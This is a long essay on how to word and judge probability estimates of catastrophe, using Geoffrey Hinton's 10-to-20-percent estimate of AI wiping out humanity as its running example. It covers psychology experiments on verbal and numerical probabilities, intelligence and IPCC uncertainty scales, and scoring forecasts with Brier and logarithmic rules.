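All four averages are within Hinton's range, and the differences between them are small enough to be due to chance. But most people who read "unlikely" thought of reasons the flood wouldn't come, while most who read "a small possibility" thought of reasons it would.

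Readers respond to numbers more as they do to "a small possibility" than to "unlikely". In another of the experiments, 802 people read one of four statements about the chance that global warming will reach 3 °C. Of those who read "10–33% probability", 79 percent said it drew their attention to the possibility that this would happen, compared with 34 percent of those who read "unlikely". So when Hinton says "10 to 20 percent", he probably makes most of his audience think about how AI might wipe out humanity, although the number implies that it probably won't. That doesn't show that they expect it to happen, since people can think about a possibility without expecting it, but it makes Huang's reading easier to understand.

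A speaker can make one estimate serve as either a warning or a reassurance by choosing which outcome to mention. Suppose someone thinks AI will lead either to annihilation or to a good future, and gives annihilation 20 percent. They can truthfully tell a parliamentary committee that there is a "20 percent chance of annihilation" and tell investors that there is an "80 percent chance of a good outcome". The committee will tend to think of ways AI could go wrong, and the investors of ways it could go right. Hinton couldn't accurately call his remaining 80 to 90 percent the chance of a good outcome, because it includes some terrible futures in which humanity survives.

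Juanchich and colleagues tested a verbal version of this switch with 497 people. Some read that under low emissions, warming of more than 2 °C was unlikely, while others read that under low emissions, warming of less than 2 °C was likely. The two statements are practically equivalent, yet people thought that more scientists would agree with the "likely" one and that better evidence supported it. A speaker who says a good future is likely may therefore seem to have more scientific support than one who says a disaster is unlikely.

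These impressions may come from how people use such phrases in conversation. In earlier work that Juanchich and colleagues describe, people tended to call a 30 percent probability "unlikely" if somebody had just estimated 50 percent, but "a chance" if somebody had just estimated 10 percent. Speakers choose the phrase that pushes the previous estimate in the direction they want, and listeners seem to know this. Anyone who volunteers that there is a chance of extinction will therefore sound as if they are correcting people who think the risk is lower. Hinton was doing that when he called it silly to say 1 percent, so listeners who hear a warning have understood him, unless they take the warning for a prediction.

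It is less clear whether direction changes how worried people are. Readers reported about the same concern whichever of the four statements about 3 °C of warming they read. In a later experiment with 873 people, "a small probability" caused more concern than "unlikely". Juanchich and colleagues also cite a computer game in which players were less likely to evacuate when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability". The probabilities in these studies were comparable to Hinton's, and some of the risks were deadly, but none threatened everyone.

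Words also convey the size of a risk less reliably than numbers do. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) found in an experiment with 1,202 people that numbers, alone or combined with words, brought readers closer to the intended probability than words alone. A percentage makes the size of a risk clearer, but it can still leave listeners unsure what the speaker wants them to do.

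### Trust after the event

*When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, by Jenkins, Harris and Lark, examines how an expert's credibility changes after an improbable disaster. In the first experiment, 291 people read a forecast in which a volcanologist called it "unlikely" that lava would flow a certain distance, gave it a "20% likelihood", or did both, in either order. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness before and after learning that the lava had gone that far.

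The expert lost some credibility with every version, most with "unlikely" and least with "20% likelihood". Adding the number in brackets after "unlikely" helped little, and people thought that forecast less correct than the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" had focused attention on the lava not arriving, so its arrival seemed to contradict the expert.

The experiments also show that the wrong-side-of-maybe fallacy is a matter of degree. In a third experiment, 246 people read a numerical forecast, centred on 20 percent, of a forest fire or a flood, and the event then happened. On a scale from 1 ("not at all correct") to 5 ("completely correct"), people with weaker number skills gave the forecast 2.8 on average and people with stronger skills gave it 3.2. If everyone had judged the forecast only by which side of 50 percent it was on, the averages should have been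 close to 1. Most people seem to have either thought it partly right or been unsure how to judge it.

Human extinction would leave nobody to judge the forecaster, so Hinton's reputation depends on what people think if the catastrophe doesn't come, which he considers more likely. Two experiments, one with 258 North Americans and a repeat with 601, tested how people judge a financial adviser when an event the adviser considered improbable happens and when it doesn't. The adviser said that a substantial rise in a company's shares was "unlikely" or had "about a 20% chance" (25 percent in the repeat), and participants imagined that they had not bought any shares.

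When the shares rose, the adviser who had given a number kept more credibility, as in the volcano experiment. When they didn't rise, the adviser who had said "unlikely" had more credibility. If the same holds for AI, decades without a catastrophe would help Hinton's reputation less than if he had called extinction "unlikely" instead of giving a number, even if he had meant the same probability.

Participants seem to have judged the adviser mainly on whether the forecast had sounded like a clear recommendation and whether following it had turned out well. After controlling for these, the researchers found that credibility hardly depended on how close the stated probability had been to the outcome. When Huang brought up the radiologists, he similarly faulted Hinton for advice that had turned out badly. A public that takes "10 to 20 percent" as advice to stop building AI may likewise judge the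 estimate by whether stopping would have been worthwhile. But the adviser was talking about a possible gain, and the participants' money was imaginary, so the study is not a good guide to how large these effects would be for warnings about AI.

Hinton was probably better off giving a number than flatly predicting doom, because a forecaster who admits the danger may not arrive has less to explain if it doesn't. Joslyn and Savelli report from experiments on weather warnings that numerical probabilities seem to offset some of the harm that false alarms do.

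### Do grave outcomes sound more probable?

The phrase "a chance" can suggest different probabilities for different events. In lecture slides, Juanchich (2024) gives the example that "a chance" of becoming deaf sounds more likely than "a chance" of catching a cold. Psychologists call this the severity effect. How common an event is also matters, since "a chance of rain" sounds more likely in England than in Spain. The extreme severity of human extinction makes "a chance" of it sound more likely, but the fact that it has never happened makes it sound less likely.

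The effect should be weaker for numbers, since "15 percent" leaves less room for interpretation than "a chance". But people don't simply adopt the number they are given. In the experiment on fires and floods, participants read the forecast of about 20 percent and then rated how likely they thought the disaster was. Their average ratings were between 3.2 and 3.5 on a scale from 1 ("not at all certain") to 7 ("completely certain"), not far below the middle. Ratings on this scale can't be converted into percentages, and the experiment had no harmless event for comparison, so it can't show that severity raised them. They do suggest that a 20 percent risk of disaster didn't seem remote to participants.

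Joslyn and Savelli also review two studies of tornado warnings, where the danger was deadly and the probabilities included Hinton's range. When the chance of a tornado was above 50 or 60 percent, maps with colour-coded probabilities led to more protective decisions than ordinary warnings did. At lower probabilities, the maps made little difference. People who already know that a danger is serious enough for a warning may not react much to learning that its probability is 15 percent.

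The severity effect is easy to confuse with a reasonable response to severity. Someone who shrugs at a 10 percent chance of drizzle but is horrified by a 10 percent chance of extinction may understand both numbers correctly. To find an error, a researcher has to ask listeners how probable they think the event is, separately from how much it matters. Axios observed that outsiders heard Hubinger's figure as they would hear a 10 percent risk of a plane crash. This doesn't show that they misunderstood the figure, because they may have understood it and been shocked that anybody would run such a risk.

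Listeners' beliefs about a speaker's motives can also change the probability they infer. Juanchich's slides give the example "Maybe this is a mistake". A listener who thinks the speaker is unsure takes "maybe" to mean about 50 percent, while one who thinks the speaker is being polite takes it to mean 80 to 100 percent. People who suspect Hinton of softening bad news may similarly adjust his estimate upward, with some reason, since his own view is above 50 percent. People who suspect he wants attention will adjust it downward. Harford notes that forecasters often do want attention or a reputation, and describes Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who thrived by advertising his more successful predictions.

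### What people do with a range

Jenkins and colleagues compared "20% likelihood" with the ranges "10–30%" and "15–25%", the second of which is as wide as Hinton's. They found no significant difference in how worried people were, how likely people thought the disaster was, or how much credibility the expert lost when it happened. The researchers suggest that people may reduce a range to a single number before using it, because nobody can take an imprecise action.

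Other studies found different results. Jenkins and colleagues cite one on cancer risk in which ranges worried people more than single numbers did, and one on terrorism in which people blamed a forecaster less after an attack if the forecast had been a range. Ranges may reassure some listeners that the expert is honest and make others doubt that the expert is competent, and which effect is stronger could depend on the subject.

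These results don't show that people usually fix on the top or bottom of a range. Joslyn and Savelli report that people often assume all the values in a range are about equally likely, which would make 15 percent the natural summary of Hinton's estimate. But many listeners hear only one end of the range because an interviewer or headline writer has already chosen it, as Nicholas Thompson did when he interviewed Hinton and gave the risk as about 20 percent. Hubinger's "more than 10 percent" has no upper end, so a listener could take it to mean 11 percent or 50 percent, and either would fit what he said.

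## How should such an estimate be worded?

Intelligence analysts and climate scientists have official phrases for reporting uncertain judgements. British analysts use the Probability Yardstick, from the UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). On that scale, a chance of about 10 to 20 percent is "highly unlikely". American analysts follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), usually known as ICD 203. They describe a chance of 5 to 20 percent as "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a scale from Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues' *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010). On that scale, "unlikely" covers 0 to 33 percent.

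| Probability | British intelligence | American intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Remote chance | Almost no chance | Very unlikely |
| 15% | Highly unlikely | Very unlikely | Unlikely |
| 30% | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely |

A newspaper could therefore follow official British usage and report that Hinton thinks AI is highly unlikely to wipe out humanity. Few readers would guess that he meant his estimate as a warning. The British government uses the same phrase to define its lowest terrorism threat level, according to Q Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work*.

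The psychologist Marie Juanchich has made the same complaint about climate reports. Her experiments showed that "unlikely" makes people think of reasons why an event won't happen. In the University of Essex's *Public trust in science undermined by IPCC risk language* (2025), she said that a 20 percent chance of extreme sea-level rise is too high for communities to ignore, but that calling it "unlikely" may make people less aware of it. The word can also make a forecast seem less well supported. In a study by Juanchich and colleagues, people thought on average that 42 out of 100 climate scientists would agree when told that the IPCC considered 3 °C of warming "unlikely", compared with 62 when told that it had "a 10–33% probability".

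### "A serious possibility"

In March 1951 an American intelligence estimate concluded that an attack on Yugoslavia by Soviet allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's planning staff asked Sherman Kent, a cofounder of the CIA's Office of National Estimates, what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled because he and his colleagues had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he then asked the other members of the board that had approved the wording. Their answers ranged from 20 percent to 80, so they had all agreed to the same sentence without agreeing on whether an attack was more likely than not.

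Many statements in the AI debate describe a risk without giving its probability. Paul Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term, and Hinton told the Guardian he was pointing to a serious risk. People who put the chance at 2 percent and at 90 percent could both agree with either statement.

Kent's solution was a chart that tied five phrases to numbers. "Almost certainly not" meant about 7 percent, give or take 5, and "probably not" meant about 30 percent, give or take 10. A 15 percent chance falls between the two ranges. Kent also wanted readers to know that when analysts called something unlikely, they meant it had about a one in four chance of happening. In a footnote, he warned that calling an important 30 percent chance "improbable", though correct, would probably sound more negative than the writer intended, and that avoiding this would take a few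 more words.

Kent used the word "possible" on its own only for important events whose chances nobody could estimate. He knew that officials rarely accept this answer, and that they ask the analyst, "what are you paid for, anyway?" Hinton gave a similar answer in 2023 when he said extinction was not inconceivable. That was honest, but it gave listeners no way to tell whether AI was more dangerous than an asteroid.

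### Do numbers beside the words help?

An official definition does little good if readers don't look it up. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu 2016) describes a survey in 17 languages that collected almost 11,000 responses. People read sentences from IPCC reports containing phrases such as "very unlikely" and said what probability they thought the authors meant. One group could consult the official table of definitions, while another saw the official range beside each phrase. In every country, people took the phrases to mean something closer to 50 percent than the authors intended. About 16 percent of the answers for "very unlikely" were within the official range when people had only the table, compared with about 32 percent when the range was beside the phrase.

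That still left two thirds of the answers outside the range. One reason may be that the IPCC's definitions don't match how people normally use the words. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2015), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built new scales from what American readers said the phrases meant to them. Between 40 and 50 percent of answers from Britain and Australia were within the new ranges, compared with about 26 percent for the IPCC's. But on the new scales, the boundary between "very unlikely" and "unlikely" is 15 percent, the middle of Hinton's range, so no single phrase covers his estimate.

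Numbers helped more in an experiment with the American intelligence phrases, whose ranges are narrower than the IPCC's and, unlike them, don't overlap. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people sentences from real intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities each phrase meant. With the phrases alone, people's ranges matched the official ones by 32 percent on average. With the official range in brackets after the phrase, the match was 66 percent. A link to the full table and a box that appeared under the mouse pointer helped much less. In Budescu's earlier survey, people opened the table only one time in eight.

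If readers rely mostly on the number, a phrase such as "unlikely" may not be needed. Mandel and Irwin found that readers understood a numerical range about as well by itself as with a phrase attached, and *On measuring agreement with numerically bounded linguistic probability schemes*, a new analysis of Wintle's data, suggests that intelligence agencies could report only the range. Omitting the phrase makes particular sense for a small chance of a disaster, because adding "unlikely" to "10 to 20 percent" only hints that listeners needn't worry.

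Writers who must use a phrase such as "unlikely" should put the number before it. In experiments described in the European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments*, readers gave most weight to whichever of the two came first. They took "unlikely [20% chance]" to mean outcomes at or beyond the limit of what could happen, just as they did "unlikely" alone. They did not read "20% chance [unlikely]" that way. Juanchich and colleagues recommend phrases that affirm the possibility, such as "a low probability of severe drought".

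Leaving out the phrase makes it less clear what the speaker recommends. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) found that phrases convey the speaker's recommendation more clearly than numbers do, while numbers convey the probability more clearly. Hinton wants people to act on his estimate, so he should give the number and then say in a separate sentence what he wants them to do.

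### Why state confidence separately?

Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the grounds for that judgement are. A 15 percent death rate gives the same likelihood whether it comes from twenty operations or ten thousand, but twenty operations justify much less confidence.

British analysts rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on how good their information is, how rigorously they have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. The rating also indicates how easily the judgement might change. American rules on the subject grew partly out of the October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programmes, which, according to National Intelligence University, used confidence language without explaining it. After the invasion, nobody found the weapons. In 2004 Congress required reviewers to check whether intelligence reports properly expressed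 uncertainty or confidence.

ICD 203 also forbids analysts to give a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, a combination that is easy to misread. A reader could take "We have low confidence that extinction is very unlikely" as a warning that extinction is likely, or "Extinction is very unlikely, but our confidence is low" as two reasons to ignore the risk. Low confidence in a 15 percent estimate means that better evidence could easily move it up or down.

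The IPCC has a stricter rule. Its authors rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and agreement as low, medium or high. They should give a probability only when their confidence is high or very high. If evidence is limited and agreement is low, they should report only that. The evidence on extinction from AI is limited and experts disagree widely, so an author who followed this rule wouldn't publish Hinton's 10 to 20 percent.

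That is a reasonable policy for an organisation whose numbers people take as scientific findings. But it leaves a government with nothing to weigh against the cost of a safety measure. The same guidance also says that information about improbable, severe outcomes can be especially important. James Painter, who has studied how journalists report climate risk, said in Future Earth's *Medium confusion* that such outcomes are a good example of why people need both likelihood and confidence. The IPCC's own system has also caused confusion. According to *Confident, likely, or both*, critics say that IPCC authors have applied the system inconsistently and that the differences between its scales are unclear.

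The British system suits AI better, because an analyst can give a likelihood and then rate confidence in it as low. An estimate like Hinton's would rate low on all three British criteria, because there are no past cases, he reached the figure by gut feeling, and the technology changes every month. He could also be more confident in a less precise claim, and he made that trade when he said he was surer of "more than 1 percent and less than 99". *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment* (Bradley, Helgeson and Hill, 2025) discusses trading precision for confidence in climate reports.

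### Is a number falsely precise?

The British government says its analysts use words so that readers won't think their judgements are more precise than they are. One of Kent's colleagues similarly accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision". A percentage sounds calculated even when it wasn't, as in Hinton's case.

"Highly unlikely" officially means about 10 to 20 percent on the British yardstick, so the phrase is as precise as Hinton's figure, but only for readers who know the yardstick. The way to avoid false precision is to use round numbers and a range wide enough for the evidence. Kent abandoned his first chart, which assigned a number to each of eleven phrases, because the evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions.

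Hinton's range may still be too narrow. *Dimensions of uncertainty communication* reports that people's intuitive probabilities tend to be overconfident when researchers compare them with what happened. If Hinton has little reason to prefer 15 percent to 5 or 40, "10 to 20 percent" is too precise. He could admit this by adding "my confidence in this is low" rather than hide it by replacing the range with "a serious risk."

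Vague words also suit people who don't want their claims checked. If an analyst calls an attack a serious possibility, the phrase fits whether or not the attack comes. Thaler, Toma and Wang (2024), in *Numbers Tell, Words Sell*, found that people use words strategically when they want to persuade rather than inform. In one of their experiments, academics chose between words and numbers when describing research results to government policymakers. An activist who privately thinks the risk is 3 percent can call it "very real" without lying, and a chief executive who thinks it is 30 percent can call it "manageable".

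Stating an estimate of human extinction as a number exposes disagreement at once, though it doesn't make the estimate easy to check. If Kent's board had written down percentages in 1951, its members would have discovered before publication that they disagreed.

### Hinton's sentence rewritten

"There is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes us out" gives a number and roughly names an event, but leaves out most of what a listener needs to compare it with another estimate. Official practice is stricter even for ordinary dangers. Under the UK government's *Risk assessment methodology* for its National Risk Register, departments estimate the chance of a defined scenario over a fixed period (five years for accidents and severe weather, two for attacks).

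Only Hinton could fill in everything he has left open, so the following version is for an imaginary expert with similar views. It is long enough for a written report.

> I estimate a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI will cause the death of every human being by the end of 2056, whether it acts on its own or people use it as a weapon. The remaining 80 to 90 percent includes futures in which most people die or machines rule the survivors. My estimate assumes that governments and companies take roughly the safety measures I now expect. My own reasoning alone would put the risk above 50 percent, but I have lowered the figure to give weight to colleagues who see less danger. It is a judgement based on how fast AI is improving and how little anyone knows about controlling machines more capable than people, not on past cases or a tested theory. I have low confidence in it, but I am much more confident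 that the risk is above 1 percent. I will lower my estimate to about 9 percent if laboratories can reliably detect deception by their own models by 2030, which I think is about 70 percent likely, and raise it to nearly 30 percent if they can't.

The last figures average about 15 percent, as they must to be consistent, and they give readers something to check in 2030. The statement also gives the chance that the event won't happen. Mastrandrea and colleagues recommend giving both chances, because people react worse to a 10 percent chance of dying than to a 90 percent chance of surviving. But the danger should come first, and the chance of avoiding it shouldn't appear alone. Readers who saw only that it was "likely that global warming will not reach 3 °C" paid about as little attention to the danger as those who saw "unlikely".

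Nobody could recite all that on television. An interview needs something that takes about twenty seconds:

> "My best guess, after listening to people who disagree with me, is a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI kills everyone in the next thirty years. Nobody can calculate the real number. AI probably won't kill everyone, but the risk is far too big to take. I'd lower my estimate if the companies could show that they can control what they're building."

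This wording leaves out the assumption about safety measures, which the expert can explain if the interviewer asks. Huang could still have said that the number isn't based on science, since the expert says so first. But it would have been much harder to treat the number as a prediction of doom, because the expert says that AI probably won't kill everyone.

A headline writer has room for even less but should keep the whole range, the event, the period, the word "chance" and the fact that it is one person's guess, as in "AI pioneer's guess: 10–20% chance AI kills everyone within 30 years". The numbers will probably be repeated accurately. Salmen, Dhami and Fiedler (2021) studied how people retell official messages about uncertainty and concluded that numbers are more likely than words to get through accurately. The caveat is easier to lose. When Kent's office had to publish tables that were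 largely guesswork, it printed a warning in red across them in case they became separated from the text. Headlines are often seen without their articles, so the word "guess" has to be in the headline too.

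## If no catastrophe comes, was the estimate wrong?

Suppose that in 2027 one expert puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity by 2057 at 15 percent, and another puts it at 1 percent. If that doesn't happen, neither expert said anything false, since both allowed for survival. But the expert who said 1 percent came closer to what happened, and it is reasonable to ask how much credit that deserves.

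### Scoring a probability

Forecasters settle such questions with a scoring rule, a formula that turns a stated probability and an outcome into a penalty. The meteorologist Glenn Brier published the Brier score in 1950, and I. J. Good, the statistician with the black box, published the logarithmic score in 1952. Both are in everyday use. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open grades people with the Brier score and its rival Metaculus uses the logarithmic one. For a stated probability x, the penalties are

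Brier: (1 − x)² if the event happens, x² if it does not;

logarithmic: −ln x if the event happens, −ln(1 − x) if it does not.

A forecaster who was certain and right gets a penalty of zero under both the Brier and logarithmic formulas. The formulas differ most when the forecaster was certain and wrong, where the Brier penalty is 1 and the logarithmic penalty is infinite.

A simpler rule, paying forecasters in proportion to the probability they gave to whatever happened, would encourage them to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of Skylar, a weather forecaster who thinks tomorrow will be sunny with probability 70 percent, cloudy with 20 and rainy with 10. She expects to earn 0.54 on average if she reports this honestly, and 0.7 if she claims to be certain of sunshine. Someone with a 15 percent credence in an AI catastrophe would also be tempted to exaggerate,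 because they would expect to earn 0.745 on average for saying 15 percent and 0.85 for saying zero.

The Brier and logarithmic scores remove the temptation because they are strictly proper. As *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) defines the term, this means that people who work out their expected penalty from their own beliefs will find it lowest when they state those beliefs, and higher for anything else. For the Brier score, the proof takes one line. If a person believes p and says x, the expected penalty is

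p(1 − x)² + (1 − p)x² = (x − p)² + p(1 − p).

Nothing the person says can change p(1 − p), and (x − p)² is zero only when x equals p.

The table gives the penalties for the two experts. Lower is better.

| | Brier, said 15% | Brier, said 1% | Log, said 15% | Log, said 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 0.0225 | 0.0001 | 0.163 | 0.010 |
| Catastrophe | 0.7225 | 0.9801 | 1.897 | 4.605 |
| Average if the chance is 15% | 0.1275 | 0.1471 | 0.423 | 0.699 |
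| Average if the chance is 1% | 0.0295 | 0.0099 | 0.180 | 0.056 |

Suppose one expert puts the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent, another puts it at 1 percent, and the true chance is 15 percent. The first expert will probably score slightly worse, because in 85 cases out of 100 there is no catastrophe. In the other 15, the first expert scores better by a margin more than ten times as large, and so does better on average. The 15 percent estimate has the better expected score whenever the true chance is above 8 percent under the Brier score, or above about 5 percent under the logarithmic score.

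An event that can happen only once may have no "true chance." The scores still work, because, as *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2020) points out, strict propriety doesn't require anyone to believe that a true underlying distribution exists. The averages in the table can be read as the scores a person with that credence expects. So someone whose credence is 15 percent would not improve their expected score by saying 1 percent, even though they think someone who says 1 percent will probably beat them.

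After the 2016 election, many people graded forecasts by which side of 50 percent they fell on. That is also a scoring rule, but a very crude one. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains that a rule with a single threshold can't distinguish between forecasts on the same side of it, so a threshold of 50 percent gives both experts the same grade. A threshold of 5 percent would separate them, and would suit a government deciding whether to buy a safety measure that is worth its cost only if the risk is above 5 percent.

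### How much survival tells us

The scores show who did better, but we need the likelihood ratio to work out how far the result should change anyone's mind. Survival had a probability of 0.99 on the 1 percent view and 0.85 on the 15 percent view, so it favours the 1 percent view by 0.99/0.85, or about 1.16 to 1. Someone who had found the two views equally credible should now give the 1 percent view a probability of about 54 percent. Someone who had found the 15 percent view three times as credible should still find it about 2.6 times as credible. A catastrophe would favour the 15 percent view by 15 to 1.

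Thirty years without a catastrophe would count against the estimate, but far too little to show that it was wrong. That would take a series of such estimates. Suppose someone gives 15 percent to each of twenty independent disasters and none of them happens. The probability of that is about 4 percent if the estimates are right and 82 percent if each risk was really 1 percent, which favours the lower figure by about 21 to 1. But if just one of the twenty disasters happened, the evidence would favour the lower figure by only 1.2 to 1.

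Pooling forecasts helps test estimates like this only if the forecasts are about separate disasters. If twenty scientists all give a 15 percent chance of human extinction from AI by 2056, they have made twenty forecasts of one event. Survival would still be only 1.16 times as likely under a 1 percent estimate as under a 15 percent one.

### Is the doomers' track record "literally horrible"?

Huang told Klein that the estimate is wrong. "Their track record is horrible," he said of AI doomers, as Scribner reported. If he is right, there should be a list of catastrophes that they considered substantially probable and that did not happen by the deadline.

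For AI catastrophe, that list is almost empty. Hinton first gave his 30-year figure in December 2024. If the risk is the same every year, two years without a catastrophe favour a 30-year estimate of 1 percent over one of 15 percent by about 1.01 to 1, and by less if Hinton expects the danger to come later. Hubinger's ten-year period began in September 2026.

Huang could add warnings about other dangers to the list. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, whatever anyone did. They didn't, and because he had given no probability, he was wrong. But a list that includes Ehrlich should also include the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle Challenger in cold weather in January 1986, and the epidemiologists who spent years warning of a pandemic before 2020. The record looks horrible or respectable depending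 on who compiles it, and it is hard to see why Hinton should be blamed for Ehrlich's mistakes or credited with the engineers' good judgement.

Warnings about particular AI models would make a more relevant series. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for some months because it feared misuse, and no disaster followed the release. If people worried about such releases had given each of twenty models a 15 percent chance of causing serious harm, and none had caused any, the record would favor Huang by 21 to 1. But they rarely gave numbers. The risks also differ between models, and a weak model's harmlessness is little evidence that a much stronger one is safe.

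His favourite example serves his purpose better. In 2016 Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, though he allowed that it might take ten. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls out tech leaders' "god complex"* notes that ten years later AI is used in nearly every part of radiology and radiologists are still in short supply. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the prediction as missed.

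Hinton can't defend that statement the way he defends his 10 to 20 percent estimate. He gave no probability, and "completely obvious" suggests he was nearly certain. If we treat it as a 100 percent forecast that hospitals would soon stop needing radiologists, it gets the worst possible score under both formulas. If he had said 80 percent, his Brier penalty would have been 0.64. That is a bad score, but a well-calibrated forecaster should expect it on one in five such forecasts.

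Hinton's failed prediction about radiologists is some evidence about his judgement, but why it failed matters more than the fact that it did. The Decoder reports that he has since admitted putting too much weight on image analysis, which is only part of a radiologist's job. A critic could reasonably suspect a similar mistake in the argument that very intelligent machines would take over, since intelligence may be only part of what it takes to seize power. That would be a reason to examine the argument more closely, but it wouldn't show that 10 to 20 percent is too high. Hinton was too certain before, and he has arguably learned something if he now gives a range and calls it a guess.

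Three more of the ledger's missed predictions, from Musk, Amodei and Sam Altman, were about how soon AI would be able to write 90 percent of code, outsmart any human, or join the workforce. None was a prediction of catastrophe. They may be evidence that these men judge the speed of AI progress poorly, but Huang would need a further argument to count them against warnings of danger.

Huang also makes a prediction in Axios' *Jensen Huang is AI's anti-doom evangelist* (2026), where he calls the idea that AI will be the end of humanity "complete nonsense". If he means that the probability is zero, he will have a perfect score after every year without a catastrophe, but so will anyone who says zero without thinking about the subject. Survival is only 1.01 times as likely at a probability of zero as at 1 percent, so a perfect score is very weak evidence for zero over 1 percent.

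### Nobody scores an extinction

People tend to examine forecasts only after something has gone wrong. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) describes a shop that sells out of strawberries by midday, after which everyone asks whether the demand forecast was any good. Nobody checks the forecast on days when strawberries are left over, so it will look too low even if it was well calibrated. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) argues that if people judge forecasters only after a catastrophe, forecasters benefit from always predicting calamity.

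Extinction reverses this bias. Only survivors could compare forecasters in 2057, so they will see only the top row of the table above. The Brier penalty in that row is always x², so the forecaster who said zero always scores best. Someone who cared only about reputation would therefore call the risk negligible, whatever they believed. This is a reason to somewhat discount the confidence of people who say there is no danger, just as the desire for attention is a reason to discount people who say there is a great deal of it.

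Some philosophers doubt that survival should count as evidence, since survivors could not have observed anything else. If the inhabitants of a thousand planets all build dangerous AI, about 850 planets survive if the risk is 15 percent, and about 990 survive if it is 1 percent. People on every surviving planet see the same record of no catastrophe, so it may seem that they can't infer from it which risk they faced.

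The philosopher John Leslie's story of a firing squad is the usual answer to the objection that survival isn't evidence because survivors couldn't have observed anything else. Fifty marksmen fire at a prisoner and all miss. The prisoner couldn't have observed being dead, but should still suspect that they missed on purpose, because survival is much more probable if they did than if they were trying to hit. Leslie seems to be right about this. An expert alive in 2027 can work out how probable survival is under each view of the risk, so learning in 2057 that people survived is evidence, even though the expert could never have learned the opposite.

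The dispute matters little for a single estimate of 15 percent. Survival favours the 1 percent view by 1.16 to 1 if Leslie is right and not at all if he is wrong. The dispute matters more to somebody who argues that humanity has already survived many supposed threats to its existence. If there were twenty, each with a supposed risk of 15 percent, survival would favour a risk of 1 percent for each by 21 to 1 if Leslie is right, and still not at all if he is wrong. The problem is smaller for disasters that leave survivors, and people can score forecasts of those in the ordinary way.

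### Warnings that work

In the 1990s programmers warned that many computers stored only the last two digits of the year and might fail when 1999 became 2000. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and on 1 January 2000 very little went wrong. Many people decided the warning had been a false alarm. They may have been partly right, since countries such as Italy and South Korea had prepared much less and also had few failures. But those countries ran a lot of software that companies elsewhere had already repaired.

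The ozone layer is a clearer case. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in refrigerators and spray cans could destroy the ozone that protects life from ultraviolet light. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase the gases out, and the layer is slowly recovering. Nobody can fairly call the warning a false alarm, because scientists had found a hole over Antarctica by 1985 and understood the chemistry well enough to calculate what further emissions would have done.

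Warnings are hard to judge by outcomes because they are often conditional estimates. The author in the earlier example puts the risk from AI at 25 percent if governments do nothing and 5 percent if they impose strict controls. If governments impose the controls and no catastrophe follows, the outcome tests only the 5 percent estimate. Prediction markets handle such cases by refunding everyone's money when the condition isn't met, as Alexander explains in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026).

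Conditional estimates can also mislead when the condition does come true. In Alexander's example, the Democrats might win an election because the economy is already bad, and it might then stay bad even though they did nothing to harm it. Similarly, governments might impose strict controls on AI only after it had shown itself to be unusually dangerous. The risk could then be higher in the world with controls than in the world without them, even though the controls helped. To find out what the controls did, we would have to rerun history without them and change nothing else. Researchers at the Forecasting Research Institute can do this in Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations, by reloading a saved game, changing one thing and looking at the range of results. We can't rerun the development of AI, and we have no theory like the ozone chemists' for calculating how it would otherwise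 have gone.

An author can abuse this defence by treating every quiet outcome as proof that the warning worked, so that nothing could count against the estimate. To guard against this, the author can say in advance which measures would lower the risk, and by how much. If nobody adopts them and no catastrophe comes, that is evidence against the estimate of the risk without them. Hinton's range has no stated condition, so it should already allow for the chance that people listen to him. If they did, he couldn't later claim that the range had assumed they wouldn't.

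### Near misses

Theodore Sorensen, an adviser to President John F. Kennedy, recalled that Kennedy had put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 "somewhere between one out of three and even". There was no war. Under the Brier score, Kennedy's estimate gets a penalty of between 0.11 and 0.25, while someone who had been confident of peace gets almost none. Few historians would conclude from those scores that the confident person had understood the crisis better.

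On the most dangerous day of the Cuban missile crisis, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts the captain wanted to fire it and another officer talked him out of it. Kennedy also didn't know that Soviet forces in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. These discoveries don't prove that the chance of war was one in three, but they make a figure such as one in a thousand very hard to defend.

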